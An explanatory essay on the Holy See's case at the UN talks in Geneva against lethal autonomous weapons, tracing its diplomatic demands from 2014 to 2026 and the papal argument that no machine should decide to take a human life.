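# The Holy See's case against machines deciding to take human life

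## The Holy See, autonomous weapons and the talks in Geneva

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and uses force against them without further human intervention. States have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. Throughout those talks the Holy See, the central authority of the Catholic Church, has argued that a machine must never decide to kill a human being. Pope Francis made this argument to G7 leaders in 2024, and Pope Leo XIV made it part of Catholic teaching in May 2026 with his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal teaching letter to the whole Church.

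Diplomats and campaigners usually call the corresponding demand "meaningful human control", the idea that people should keep real control over the use of force, not just a formal say in it. They disagree about what that requires.

### The Holy See in international law

The Holy See is the pope together with the offices through which he governs the Church. Vatican City, the small territory in Rome where he lives, is a separate and much younger entity. Italy annexed the Papal States in 1870, and the popes exercised no sovereignty over any territory until the Lateran Treaty of 1929, but they continued to conclude treaties and exchange envoys.

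Lawyers still disagree about how to classify the Holy See. Ryngaert, in *The Legal Status of the Holy See*, denies that it is a state, partly because its remit is spiritual and worldwide, but notes that it joins intergovernmental organisations, signs treaties, and sends and receives ambassadors, rights that almost no other non-state body has. Morss (2015), in *The International Legal Status of the Vatican/Holy See Complex*, finds that the usual grounds for treating the Vatican and the Holy See together as a state are inadequate. Even so, the Holy See has full diplomatic relations with 183 of the UN's 193 members, according to its mission to the UN in New York.

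The Holy See has been a permanent observer at the UN since 6 April 1964 and, according to its mission, holds that status by choice. Under the UN General Assembly's *Participation of the Holy See in the work of the United Nations* (2004), its delegates may join the general debate, reply to other speakers and circulate papers as official documents of the Assembly. They may not vote or put forward candidates.

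The Holy See has a stronger position in the weapons talks because it is a full party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which they take place. The treaty bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. The UN's official record of parties, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, dates the Holy See's accession to 22 July 1997. The Holy See accepted all three original protocols, which deal with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. The archbishop who speaks for the Vatican in Geneva has the title of Permanent Observer, but in the CCW he has the same formal standing as the delegates of Russia or the United States.

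The Holy See, which has no army beyond the Swiss Guard, gave a reason for wanting that seat in the declaration it filed on joining. It described the recent changes to the protocol on mines as "insufficient and inadequate" and presented its accession as support for a total ban on anti-personnel mines. It thus joined a treaty that regulated a weapon in order to press the other parties to ban it. Its lack of an army can count for or against it, since it has no arms programme to protect but would also give up nothing if it got the bans it asks for.

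### What the weapon does and what the person does

Much of the argument about autonomous weapons depends on splitting an attack into functions and asking who performs each one. For example, a drone patrolling a road near a front line detects an object when its camera and software pick it out from the background. It identifies the object when the software classes it as an armoured vehicle and not a tractor. It selects a target when it singles out this vehicle for attack from everything it has identified, and it engages the target when it fires.

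The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and watches over the law of war, bases its definition of LAWS on these steps. Glatz quotes the definition in *Vatican official* as "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions". The critical functions are selecting a target and attacking it. The ICRC includes searching, detecting, identifying and tracking in selection. Other kinds of autonomy do not count, so a drone that takes off, avoids trees and flies home by itself is not a LAWS if a person chooses the target and fires.

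Autonomy in this sense does not require much intelligence. Glatz's report describes the land mine as the first autonomous weapon. A mine cannot tell a soldier from a child, but once someone has buried it, it explodes when stepped on, without any further human decision. Artificial intelligence now allows a weapon to search for its victims and software to sort them into categories.

Official definitions vary in the functions they list. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without intervention by a human agent. The working definition that states in Geneva were using in July 2024, which the campaign group Article 36 (2024) reproduced with comments, also described a system that can "select and engage" a target after activation. By December 2025, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that works on the subject under the CCW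 had added identification to the definition. Its draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), requires that the system be able to "identify, select, and engage a target".

The extra verb matters because a weapon has to perform every function in such a list to meet the definition. If a person identifies the target and the machine does the rest, a manufacturer or a government could argue that the weapon falls outside the definition. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will reported that the GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, added a subparagraph to address the worry that "identify" would narrow the scope. He also dropped a passage defining "lethal".

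It is also hard to say how specific a person's instruction must be before the person, and not the machine, has chosen the target. In den Bosch gave an answer at the GGE's final session in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. If the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined the group of targets, for example a particular formation they have identified, the choice is theirs. If they have given the system only a category, and the system determines which objects in it to attack, the weapon remains within the definition. An order to destroy "those four tanks by the bridge" therefore leaves the choice with people, while an order to destroy "any tank in this valley" leaves it to the system. In a working paper for that session, the ICRC (2026) called the definition workable and principled and urged states not to narrow it. The definition serves the GGE's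 own work, however, and no definition binds all states.

Human involvement comes in degrees. Suppose the drone has found its armoured vehicle:

- The drone sends a picture to an operator and waits. Unless the operator approves, nothing happens. Writers on the subject call this having a human "in the loop".
- The drone announces that it will fire in ten seconds, and the operator can stop it. This is a human "on the loop".
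- The drone fires, and the operator learns of it afterwards or not at all. The human is "out of the loop".

The change from approving attacks to interrupting them is significant because it reverses what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is distracted, overloaded or cut off by jamming, an attack that requires approval does not happen, but one that proceeds unless interrupted does.

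An operator who is absent may still have set limits on a machine in advance. Dominique Lambert, a professor at the University of Namur, describes several such limits in de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi's *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*, a volume with an editorial by members of the Holy See's Geneva mission. People can fix the area in which the machine operates, restrict it to waters or airspace where they are sure there are no civilians, set a point at which it shuts down or returns to human supervision, and program it to take only certain actions. Lambert calls this indirect supervision. It is weaker over machines that learn without a tutor or rewrite their own code, which Lambert calls "innovative". The editorial accordingly sorts weapons into controlled, supervised, autonomous and innovative ones, and describes the last as the most worrying because they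 may depart from the objectives that a responsible person set.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets and leaves the formal decision to a person. It might go through drone footage and intercepted calls, mark two hundred buildings as probable command posts and rank them by importance. An officer then approves or rejects each strike, and a pilot carries out the approved ones. The software has detected, identified and, in a sense, selected the targets, but it is not a LAWS under the definitions above because a person must approve each strike. If the same list went directly to a fleet of armed drones, the software would be part of a LAWS. The legal category therefore depends on the approval step alone, regardless of how carefully the officer performs it.

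### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

States agree that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to LAWS, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. Three of this law's rules recur throughout the debate, and all three are in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty to which the Holy See is a party.

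Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or their property. A gunner who sees a man on a roof holding a long, dark object must judge whether it is a rifle or a camera tripod, and hold fire if he is still unsure.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. A sniper on top of a full apartment block is a lawful target, but destroying the whole block to kill him would be unlawful.

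Under the principle of precaution, attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, including through their choice of weapon and timing. A commander who can destroy a bridge just as well at three in the morning as at noon, when a market crowd is crossing, has to wait for the night. If a crowded bus turns onto the bridge as the aircraft approaches, the commander must weigh the attack again and call it off if the harm would now be excessive.

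These tasks are not equally hard for a machine. Telling a tank from a tractor is partly a matter of recognising shapes, and software can get better at that. Proportionality requires comparing expected deaths with military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Precaution depends on someone, or something, noticing that the situation has changed since the order was given.

The law also judges attackers by what they knew. When they joined the CCW, Canada and Israel each declared that commanders must be judged on the information available to them at the time, not on what emerges later. That standard is fair for an officer with a map and a scout's report, but it becomes awkward when the information is a machine's classification that the officer had no way to check.

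Governments disagree about whether this calls for new law. Russia, the United States and others say existing law is enough and oppose new binding rules. Other governments, in den Bosch told Le Poidevin, want new rules to close gaps in accountability, because humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines.

### How the CCW works

States adopted the CCW in October 1980, and it entered into force in December 1983. Its purpose, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), is to ban or restrict weapons that cause unjustifiable suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention now has 128 parties. It provides a general framework, and the prohibitions are in protocols that states accept one by one. When a new weapon causes alarm, states can negotiate a new protocol, as they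 did in 1995 for lasers designed to blind. Enforcement has been contentious from the beginning. When China signed, it complained that the treaty had no provision for supervising compliance or verifying violations, and France and Italy regretted the same gap.

The parties began their work on autonomous weapons with informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, where delegations and invited specialists exchanged views without drafting anything binding. The Holy See contributed statements or papers to all three. The parties hold a review conference roughly every five years to take stock of the treaty, and the one at the end of 2016 set up the GGE, which first met in 2017. Despite its name, the GGE consists of government delegations, and any party can take part.

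The group's powers were narrow. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, its mandate was to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. The result could lead to a binding protocol, a political declaration or nothing. The group had ten days for this in 2026, five in March and five from 31 August. It worked from a "rolling text" that the chair revised between sessions and that described the human role as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The decision to launch treaty negotiations belonged to the parties, who could take it at the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026.

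In these talks, the chair declares a text adopted by consensus if no delegation formally objects. A government that dislikes a paragraph may let it pass and record its own reading afterwards. The GGE adopted its final report in September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post about the report on the *European Journal of International Law*'s blog, EJIL:Talk!, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?".

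A single state can block a decision under this rule by objecting. More often it can get weaker wording in exchange for not objecting. No part of the rolling text was settled until all of it was, so an objection to one paragraph put the others at risk too. The Holy See can also block decisions, but that power is of little use to it because it wants the talks to produce a result.

In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) reported that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October 2026. A week earlier, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had circulated a proposal for the review conference that called for fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Three weeks after the vote, the conference ended without a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, an outcome that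 Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, describes as minimal. The voting rules put the Holy See at a disadvantage because it has no vote in the General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution, but has full rights in the CCW, where a majority is not enough.

However, no state can prevent the others from negotiating elsewhere. In 2024 Article 36 called for negotiations in a forum "where progress cannot be blocked" and pointed to the General Assembly. In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that, without agreement in Geneva, some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty. A group of governments did this in 1997 over anti-personnel mines, the weapon that had brought the Holy See into the CCW. The CCW parties had been unable to go beyond restrictions, so the group negotiated a total ban outside it. Well over 150 states joined. Russia, China and the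 United States did not, and by 2026 several European members were withdrawing because they felt threatened by Russia.

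## What the Holy See has asked for at the UN since 2014

In November 2026 the Holy See asked the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for an immediate moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons systems and a binding treaty that would ban some of them and regulate the rest. It also wanted an international organisation for artificial intelligence. Its delegates had at first asked only for a ban, and added the other requests over about ten years.

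### The call for a ban, 2013–2018

In November 2013, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then the Holy See's representative in Geneva, addressed autonomous weapons and drones together at the annual meeting of the CCW's parties (Tomasi, 2013, *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones, November 14, 2013*). The parties agreed there to convene the first informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, which took place in May 2014. Tomasi said at that meeting that well-programmed machines could not truly replace human beings in decisions over life and death.

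Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014) reproduces a text in which Tomasi made two claims about the law. He said that autonomous weapons could not comply with humanitarian law, because compliance takes "human qualities that they inherently lack". He also said that compliance would not be enough, because these weapons had, "like drones, a huge deficit" that the rules of war could not make up for by themselves. Better software might one day overcome the first objection but not the second. Since a person flies an armed drone and decides when it fires, the comparison suggests that Tomasi was worried about distance as well as autonomy, though the demands that followed dealt with autonomy.

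The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, counted the Holy See among the first five governments to back a ban, with Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt and Pakistan. The Holy See put its case in writing for the next two expert meetings. It submitted a paper on the ethical questions raised by the use of LAWS in April 2015, and a working paper, *Elements Supporting the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, in April 2016. A working paper carries more weight than a speech because it joins the meeting's documents, where other delegations can quote or answer it. De La Rochefoucauld and Saldi collected the Holy See's UN statements on the subject in their volume.

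Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, Tomasi's successor, repeated the demand at the annual meeting of the CCW's parties on 22 November 2018. Catholic News Agency quotes him urging them to make "a courageous and enlightened decision of prohibiting LAWS", as they had done with other weapons. France and Germany had proposed a weaker political declaration, while Austria, Brazil and Chile wanted a binding treaty. Jurkovič did not dismiss any of these proposals. According to Catholic Focus' *Fully automated and autonomous lethal weapons systems must be banned now*, he said they shared a need to work multilaterally and to keep the human person at the heart of decisions to use force.

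Jurkovič argued for a ban as a preventive measure, and the CCW had a good precedent. Its parties banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them in battle. A government gives up a weapon more readily when it has not yet bought any or trained its soldiers to rely on them. This argument is much weaker now than it was in 2018. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) notes that by November 2026, drones and systems with artificial intelligence had become common in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. Not all of those systems are LAWS, but armies that already fight with them have more to lose from a ban than they did in 2018.

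### A treaty and a moratorium, 2021–2026

In August 2021 Monsignor John Putzer, then in charge of the Holy See's Geneva mission, warned the GGE about swarms of small attack drones. Drones in a swarm coordinate with one another in flight, which makes a swarm much harder for a human to control than a single drone. If fifty drones divide up a set of targets within seconds, no operator can realistically consider each strike.

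In December 2021 the Holy See submitted a working paper, CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3, to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference. A footnote in Catholic News World's *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for a Ban on Lethal A.I* (2024) gives its title as *Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The phrase "normative and operational framework" came from the GGE's mandate, so the Holy See was now stating its objections in the terms the other delegations were using.

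*Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (Zengarini, 2021) reported that the Holy See was disappointed by the GGE's minimal progress towards negotiations and had called for a legally binding instrument. Such an instrument places legal duties on the states that ratify it, whereas states can abandon a political declaration more easily. The Holy See wanted the instrument to go together with the promotion of peaceful uses of artificial intelligence. Its proposal for an International Organisation for Artificial Intelligence also dates from 2021, according to InfoVaticana. Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Vatican's secretary for relations with states and in effect its foreign minister, took that proposal to the UN General Assembly in September 2023 and called for adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight of weapons.

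Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's representative in Geneva since 2023, made a less noticeable change in March 2024. Vatican News' *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) reports that he repeated the Holy See's commitment to abolishing war and urged the GGE to prioritize the "prohibition and regulation" of autonomous weapons. Since a total ban would leave nothing to regulate, his wording fits what diplomats call the two-tier approach, in which a treaty bans some autonomous weapons and sets rules for the rest. The ICRC had recommended such a treaty in 2021, and in October 2023 its president and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly asked states for both prohibitions and restrictions.

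Pope Francis spoke to the G7 on 14 June 2024 and asked its leaders to ban the use of LAWS. Balestrero drew heavily on that speech when he returned to the GGE on 26 August. In his statement, he also welcomed a conference on autonomous weapons that Austria had hosted in Vienna in April, and took it as a sign of a growing "conscience publique" that governments could not ignore. The French phrase recalls the Martens clause, which appears in several treaties on the law of war, including the preamble to the CCW. Under this clause, people not covered by a specific rule are still protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Lawyers dispute whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful without a treaty, so a delegation that relies on it still has good reason to ask for one.

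Catholic News World's headline described the August statement as a call for a ban, while Catholic News Agency's *Vatican again calls for a moratorium on killer robots* (2024) described it as a call for a moratorium. The Holy See wanted both, with the moratorium to last until a treaty was ready. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had asked every state to declare its own moratorium in 2013, before the Geneva talks began.

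The Holy See's diplomats in New York described a ban in several ways. Later in 2024, the Holy See Mission welcomed Guterres's recommendation of a treaty by 2026 against LAWS "that operate without human control or supervision". The mission's sentence left out his recommendation to regulate all other autonomous weapons. The following May, in a statement on the protection of civilians, the Holy See Mission (2025) supported a treaty prohibiting LAWS by 2026, without limiting the ban to any type. The mission's *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* objects to LAWS that "lack the appropriate human control".

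These differences affect what a treaty would forbid. If every LAWS is by definition outside human control, a ban on LAWS without human control would cover all of them. If people can control such a weapon by limiting in advance where it goes and what it may attack, the ban would not cover those controlled this way. The Holy See's statements from New York can support either reading.

In February 2026, Monsignor Daniel Pacho, the Vatican Secretariat of State's official for multilateral affairs, renewed the call for a moratorium at the Conference on Disarmament. The conference is a separate body in Geneva that also works by consensus and has not produced a treaty since the 1990s. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) contrasts the speech with a memo from the previous month in which the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the armed forces to build more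 AI and autonomy into their planning, tactics and experiments. According to Nhip Cau Tam Giao's *Holy See* (2026), an account on a Vietnamese Catholic site, Pacho lamented that diplomacy based on force was replacing dialogue and the search for consensus.

### Leo XIV's appeal of 30 October 2026

Pope Leo XIV made his own appeal on 30 October 2026, the day after the General Assembly's vote on autonomous weapons and seventeen days before the review conference opened. He said that artificial intelligence must be "disarmed" (Silverman 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*) and asked the states about to meet in Geneva to adopt concrete measures to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons (ABC Color 2026, *El papa exhorta a que adopten medidas concretas para prohibir las armas*). Kathpress' *Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz* reports that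 he made the appeal at a conference on artificial intelligence in the Vatican, while Silverman quotes it from a post on X.

Leo made this request as part of a broader argument about technology. He said the future of artificial intelligence was "not pre-determined", and that people had a responsibility to guide its applications, change them and sometimes reject them. He preferred a reliable system that serves people to a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his remark that "machines are tools, not persons". According to Kathpress, he also called for effective institutions, international oversight and clear responsibilities, which is close to what the Holy See's diplomats had been requesting since 2021.

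Leo chose a different audience from Francis, who had addressed the G7, a group of wealthy democracies that does not include Russia or China. Both countries are parties to the CCW, as is the United States, and any of the three could block a treaty there. In a joint statement in August, which Silverman quotes, Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, had already called the review conference "the clearest path available" to negotiations on a binding instrument. They also said that the world was close to crossing a moral red line, "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines".

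Leo asked for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in general, whereas Guterres and Spoljaric's red line concerned machines that target people. The Holy See's diplomats took up this narrower category in the paper they submitted three weeks later.

### The working paper for the review conference

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, and the Holy See submitted its paper as CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10. Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026) dates the paper 19 November. Delegates had one day left by then, so the paper probably had little effect on what they agreed. It is more useful as a record of the Holy See's position for later talks.

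Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the paper's four parts: an introduction, a part on human dignity, a part on "effective and self-aware human agency" and a closing part on what states should do next. The demands thus rest on an account of human dignity and an account of what a responsible human decision involves.

The Holy See started from the GGE's final report of 3 September and argued, in InfoVaticana's account, that it was time to turn the knowledge experts had gathered into a concrete framework. It called this urgent, warning that battlefields are becoming test sites for ever more autonomous weapons, according to PCh24.pl's *Stolica Apostolska podkreśla* (2026). If the weapons develop faster than the safeguards, it said, the result could be a "moral, legal and regulatory gap". Catholic Culture quotes a further warning that "unforeseen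 interactions between algorithms of opposing factions" could make a conflict escalate quickly and uncontrollably.

The paper also explains what Leo meant by disarming artificial intelligence. According to PCh24.pl's summary, disarming a technology means accepting that states should hold back some technical possibilities, or put them under shared limits, if they threaten human dignity and the future of peace. InfoVaticana adds that the Holy See denied opposing progress. The word "disarm" therefore covers limits as well as abolition, which makes Leo's appeal easier to reconcile with a treaty that would allow some autonomous weapons.

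The Holy See kept the debate over just war out of the paper, although Cardinal Michael Czerny, presenting the encyclical in Sofia the same week, said that the pope considers just war theory outdated. As InfoVaticana points out, the paper also does not question the lawfulness of armed defence. Few governments would negotiate over a text that cast doubt on their right to defend themselves. The paper keeps to humanitarian law, which applies to every side in a war, whoever is in the right.

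### What the demands would cover

The Holy See's main demand, as Catholic Culture quotes it, is for a "moratorium on the development and use of LAWS". It also asked for an explicit ban on weapons that target people and weapons that "can be expected to cause accidental human casualties" when used. InfoVaticana, relying on a Vatican News summary, describes a proposal in two stages. States would begin the moratorium immediately while they negotiated a treaty, which would then ban these two categories and regulate other systems.

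Under this plan, the temporary moratorium would be stricter than the permanent treaty, because it applies to all LAWS, including those the treaty would later allow. Some warships carry a gun that detects incoming missiles and shoots them down by itself, because a human operator would be too slow. The gun identifies, selects and engages its targets, so it meets the main test in the GGE's draft definition. A moratorium on the use of LAWS would require navies to switch off the gun's automatic mode until the treaty was finished. The Holy See may have meant only weapons that kill people, but then it would need a definition of "lethal", which the GGE's chair had taken out of the draft.

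Inspectors would also find the moratorium hard to verify. The only difference between a drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that does not may be a software setting, which an army can change overnight. But a moratorium would be quicker to start than a treaty, because each government can declare one without waiting for consensus in Geneva.

The ban on weapons that target people would clearly cover a drone that searches a street for human shapes and attacks the ones it classes as soldiers. It might also cover a drone that searches for tanks, since a tank usually has three or four people inside. The treaty would regulate this second drone if a weapon's target is whatever its sensors look for, but ban it if the target includes the people the attacker means to kill. A large share of the autonomous weapons that armies might want falls into this category, so negotiators would have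 to settle the point early.

The wording on accidental casualties resembles the rule of proportionality in the first Additional Protocol, which covers attacks that "may be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life". But the Holy See wrote "accidental" instead of "incidental" and "human" instead of "civilian", and it left out the condition that the harm must be excessive. Accidental deaths, in ordinary English, come from mistakes and malfunctions, while incidental deaths are side effects that a commander foresees and accepts, such as the death of a cleaner in a headquarters he decides to bomb.

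If the Holy See meant mistakes, its ban would cover unreliable weapons and come close to the ICRC's 2021 proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. If it meant side effects, the ban would go far beyond existing law. A pilot may sometimes lawfully bomb a target knowing that a civilian will die, but the ban would rule out the same attack by an autonomous weapon. It would permit hardly any autonomous weapons except those used against missiles, drones or uncrewed boats, well away from people.

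The ICRC's proposal is one model for regulating the autonomous weapons that a treaty did not ban. It would limit the types of target, the area and duration of an attack, and the situations in which armies may use such weapons. It would also require supervision by people who can step in. These are much the same limits that Lambert described in de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi's volume.

The Holy See also revived its proposal for an International Organisation for Artificial Intelligence, which according to InfoVaticana would supervise the development of these systems. This would address the CCW's lack of any way to check compliance. The closest existing model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites. The Holy See was a founding member in 1957. The agency's inspectors can weigh uranium and seal storerooms, but those methods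 don't work on a targeting program, which its owner can copy in seconds. An AI organisation would have to inspect companies, computing centres and weapons tests, all of which governments guard closely.

The move from a ban to two tiers is in one sense a retreat, since the Holy See now accepts that some LAWS may be lawful. But the new position follows more closely from Tomasi's 2014 objection to machines taking decisions over human life and death, because a gun that shoots down an empty missile takes no such decision. The change also had a practical advantage in a forum that works by consensus, as the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC were already promoting a treaty of this design. The shift is not complete, though, because Leo still asked for a general ban in October 2026.

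Through all these changes the Holy See has held that a person must make any decision to kill, and that existing humanitarian law is not enough to ensure this. Its specific demands, however, apply only to LAWS and would not cover decision-support systems. According to PCh24.pl, the Holy See did warn in the same working paper that relying too much on automated assessments can weaken human judgement, even under formal supervision.

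## The claim that no machine should choose to end a life

The Holy See's demands in Geneva rest on a moral claim that Pope Francis put to the G7 leaders on 14 June 2024: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." The Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024) contains the whole address, which is mostly about other uses of artificial intelligence. Only one paragraph is about weapons, but it builds on a distinction Francis drew earlier in the address between choosing and deciding.

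Francis said that a machine makes a "technical choice" among several possibilities, either by applying fixed criteria or by statistical inference. People can also decide, which takes practical wisdom, the *phronesis* of Greek philosophy. A navigation program that sends an ambulance down the faster of two roads has made a technical choice. If the driver then stops for a badly injured cyclist although she already has a patient on board, she has made a decision, because she had to judge what she owed to each of them. Francis accepted that machines make technical choices, but he objected to letting such a choice settle whether someone dies.

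The Italian wording differs slightly. Business24, an Italian news outlet, quotes Francis as saying that no machine should choose *se togliere la vita*, "whether to take life", which covers sparing someone as well as killing. ANSA's *Pope says no machine can take human life* (2024) reports him asking for "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners use, whereas the official English text uses "proper human control".

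The G7 leaders did not take up his call for a ban. According to PBS's *Pope Francis will be first pontiff to address G7 summit*, they recognised the need for a framework for responsible military use of AI and encouraged states to comply with international law.

### From a speech to an encyclical

Catholics owe some papal statements more assent than others. The Second Vatican Council, an assembly of bishops held from 1962 to 1965, asked them for a "religious submission of mind and will" to a pope's teaching even when he does not speak infallibly. It said they can tell how firmly he means a teaching from the kind of document he uses, how often he repeats the teaching and how he phrases it. A speech to politicians ranks low among the kinds of papal document.

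Seven months later, two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, repeated Francis's sentence in *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a long note on artificial and human intelligence. In support, they wrote that lethal autonomous weapons cause grave ethical concern because they lack the "unique human capacity for moral judgment and ...". The social ethicist Filipović, in an essay also titled *Antiqua et nova*, classes the note as doctrinal. Francis approved it and ordered its publication, which gives it papal backing, but it is the work of his officials and ranks below an encyclical.

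Leo XIV (2026) made the claim in his own name in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical he signed on 15 May 2026 and published on 25 May. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that the signing fell on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour, which began modern Catholic social doctrine. Encyclicals are among the weightiest documents that popes normally issue. Leo phrased the claim as a prohibition, writing that "it is not permissible" to entrust lethal decisions to artificial systems. By then the Holy See had been repeating the claim for twelve years. The claim therefore does well on all three of the council's tests, although it is not infallible and a later pope could revise it.

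The Church distinguishes such a principle from practical judgements about how to apply it. Catholics can in good conscience argue against a moratorium they think unworkable, but they contradict the encyclical if they hold that software may decide whom to kill. Most delegates in Geneva have no duty to accept the pope's teaching, so the Holy See has to persuade them with reasons.

### The argument in four steps

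Leo gives his reasons in paragraph 198. He starts from talk of "artificial moral agents", as if machines could tell right from wrong more consistently than a human being. With the unstated steps filled in, his answer is:

1. Moral judgement requires conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person.
2. A machine has none of these.
3. Deciding to kill someone requires moral judgement.
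4. Therefore no one may give that decision to a machine.

Paragraph 198 contains the first premise and the conclusion. Leo supports the second premise near the end of the encyclical, where he writes that no computational system can create a conscience that discerns good from evil. He leaves the third premise unstated, probably because few people would deny it. According to Catholic World Report, the Holy See used the same argument in its November 2026 working paper and added that handing lethal decisions to AI separates decision-makers from the "human cost of conflicts". The US bishops' conference's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare* also quotes the argument as the Church's reason for keeping such decisions with human moral agents.

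The conclusion does not quite follow from the premises, which show that a machine cannot make the decision properly, and perhaps cannot make it at all. To conclude that no one may leave the decision to a machine, Leo also needs the principle that people must not hand a task requiring moral judgement to something incapable of it. That principle has exceptions. A hospital with one ventilator and two equally sick patients may toss a coin, because the doctors exercised moral judgement when they chose that method. An army could likewise argue that people exercised moral judgement before it sent a carefully tested weapon into a valley full of enemy tanks.

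Leo therefore has to show that someone must judge each killing, or at least each attack, and that a general judgement made in advance is not enough. His first premise offers three grounds for this. Conscience concerns the abilities of whoever kills, recognition concerns the victim's dignity, and responsibility concerns who answers for the death.

### Conscience and the ability to judge

The Holy See's diplomats have relied mostly on the first of these grounds. Archbishop Balestrero told the GGE in March 2024 that machines are "objects and not subjects" and so cannot truly think, feel or decide, Vatican News reported. That August he said that nothing could replicate the human capacity for moral judgement, according to Catholic News Agency. In the 2026 working paper, the Holy See applied the point to the law of war, arguing that distinction and proportionality require human virtues that are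 "unique and irreplaceable", according to InfoVaticana.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known case on the other side. In his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and at the Geneva expert meeting of May 2014, he argued that robots might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A soldier who waits to be sure that a man is armed may be killed, but a robot has no life to protect, so its owners can program it to hold fire until the evidence is clear. It also does not panic or avenge a dead friend. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

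Arkin also described how such a robot would work. Its control software proposes a shot, and a separate component, which he called an ethical governor, blocks it unless constraints taken from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement permit it. If the robot causes more harm than expected, another component restricts its use of weapons from then on, roughly as guilt might restrain a soldier.

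A robot could do all this without a conscience, and Arkin did not say otherwise. It would conform to the rules without understanding them, as a lift conforms to its weight limit by not moving when it is overloaded. The Holy See Mission has objected that LAWS can never be morally responsible subjects capable of complying with international law. But a robot that conforms to the rule of distinction protects civilians just as well as a soldier who obeys it. If machines come to do this reliably, the Holy See cannot base its case on their inability to act lawfully.

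The Holy See's case is stronger where the law leaves something to judgement. Proportionality is the clearest example because, as Francis told the G7, algorithms can examine only realities that someone has put into numbers. Suppose a staff officer sets the limit at five civilian deaths for a certain class of target. Months later a robot finds such a target in a building with four people in it, and fires. When the officer set the limit, he knew nothing about the building, the people or what destroying the target would achieve that day. The robot only applied his limit, so nobody judged whether this attack was proportionate.

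Conscience can also lead a soldier to disobey his own side. A ruler who wants to shoot demonstrators needs willing troops, and troops have sometimes refused. A ruler who controls a robot's software can remove the constraints in its governor. Arkin's comparison assumes an army that wants to obey the law but has trouble getting its soldiers to do so. Archbishop Tomasi, who spoke at the same 2014 meeting, preferred to rely on precaution, and warned in Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi* (2014) that "good intentions could be the beginning to a slippery slope".

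The encyclical leaves room for part of Arkin's design. At the end of paragraph 198, Leo says it is still important to instil values and sound judgement in artificial systems, as far as possible, and to let AI models establish appropriate boundaries. A governor that stopped a soldier's rifle from firing at an ambulance would enforce such a boundary without deciding to kill anyone, so Leo's argument hardly counts against it.

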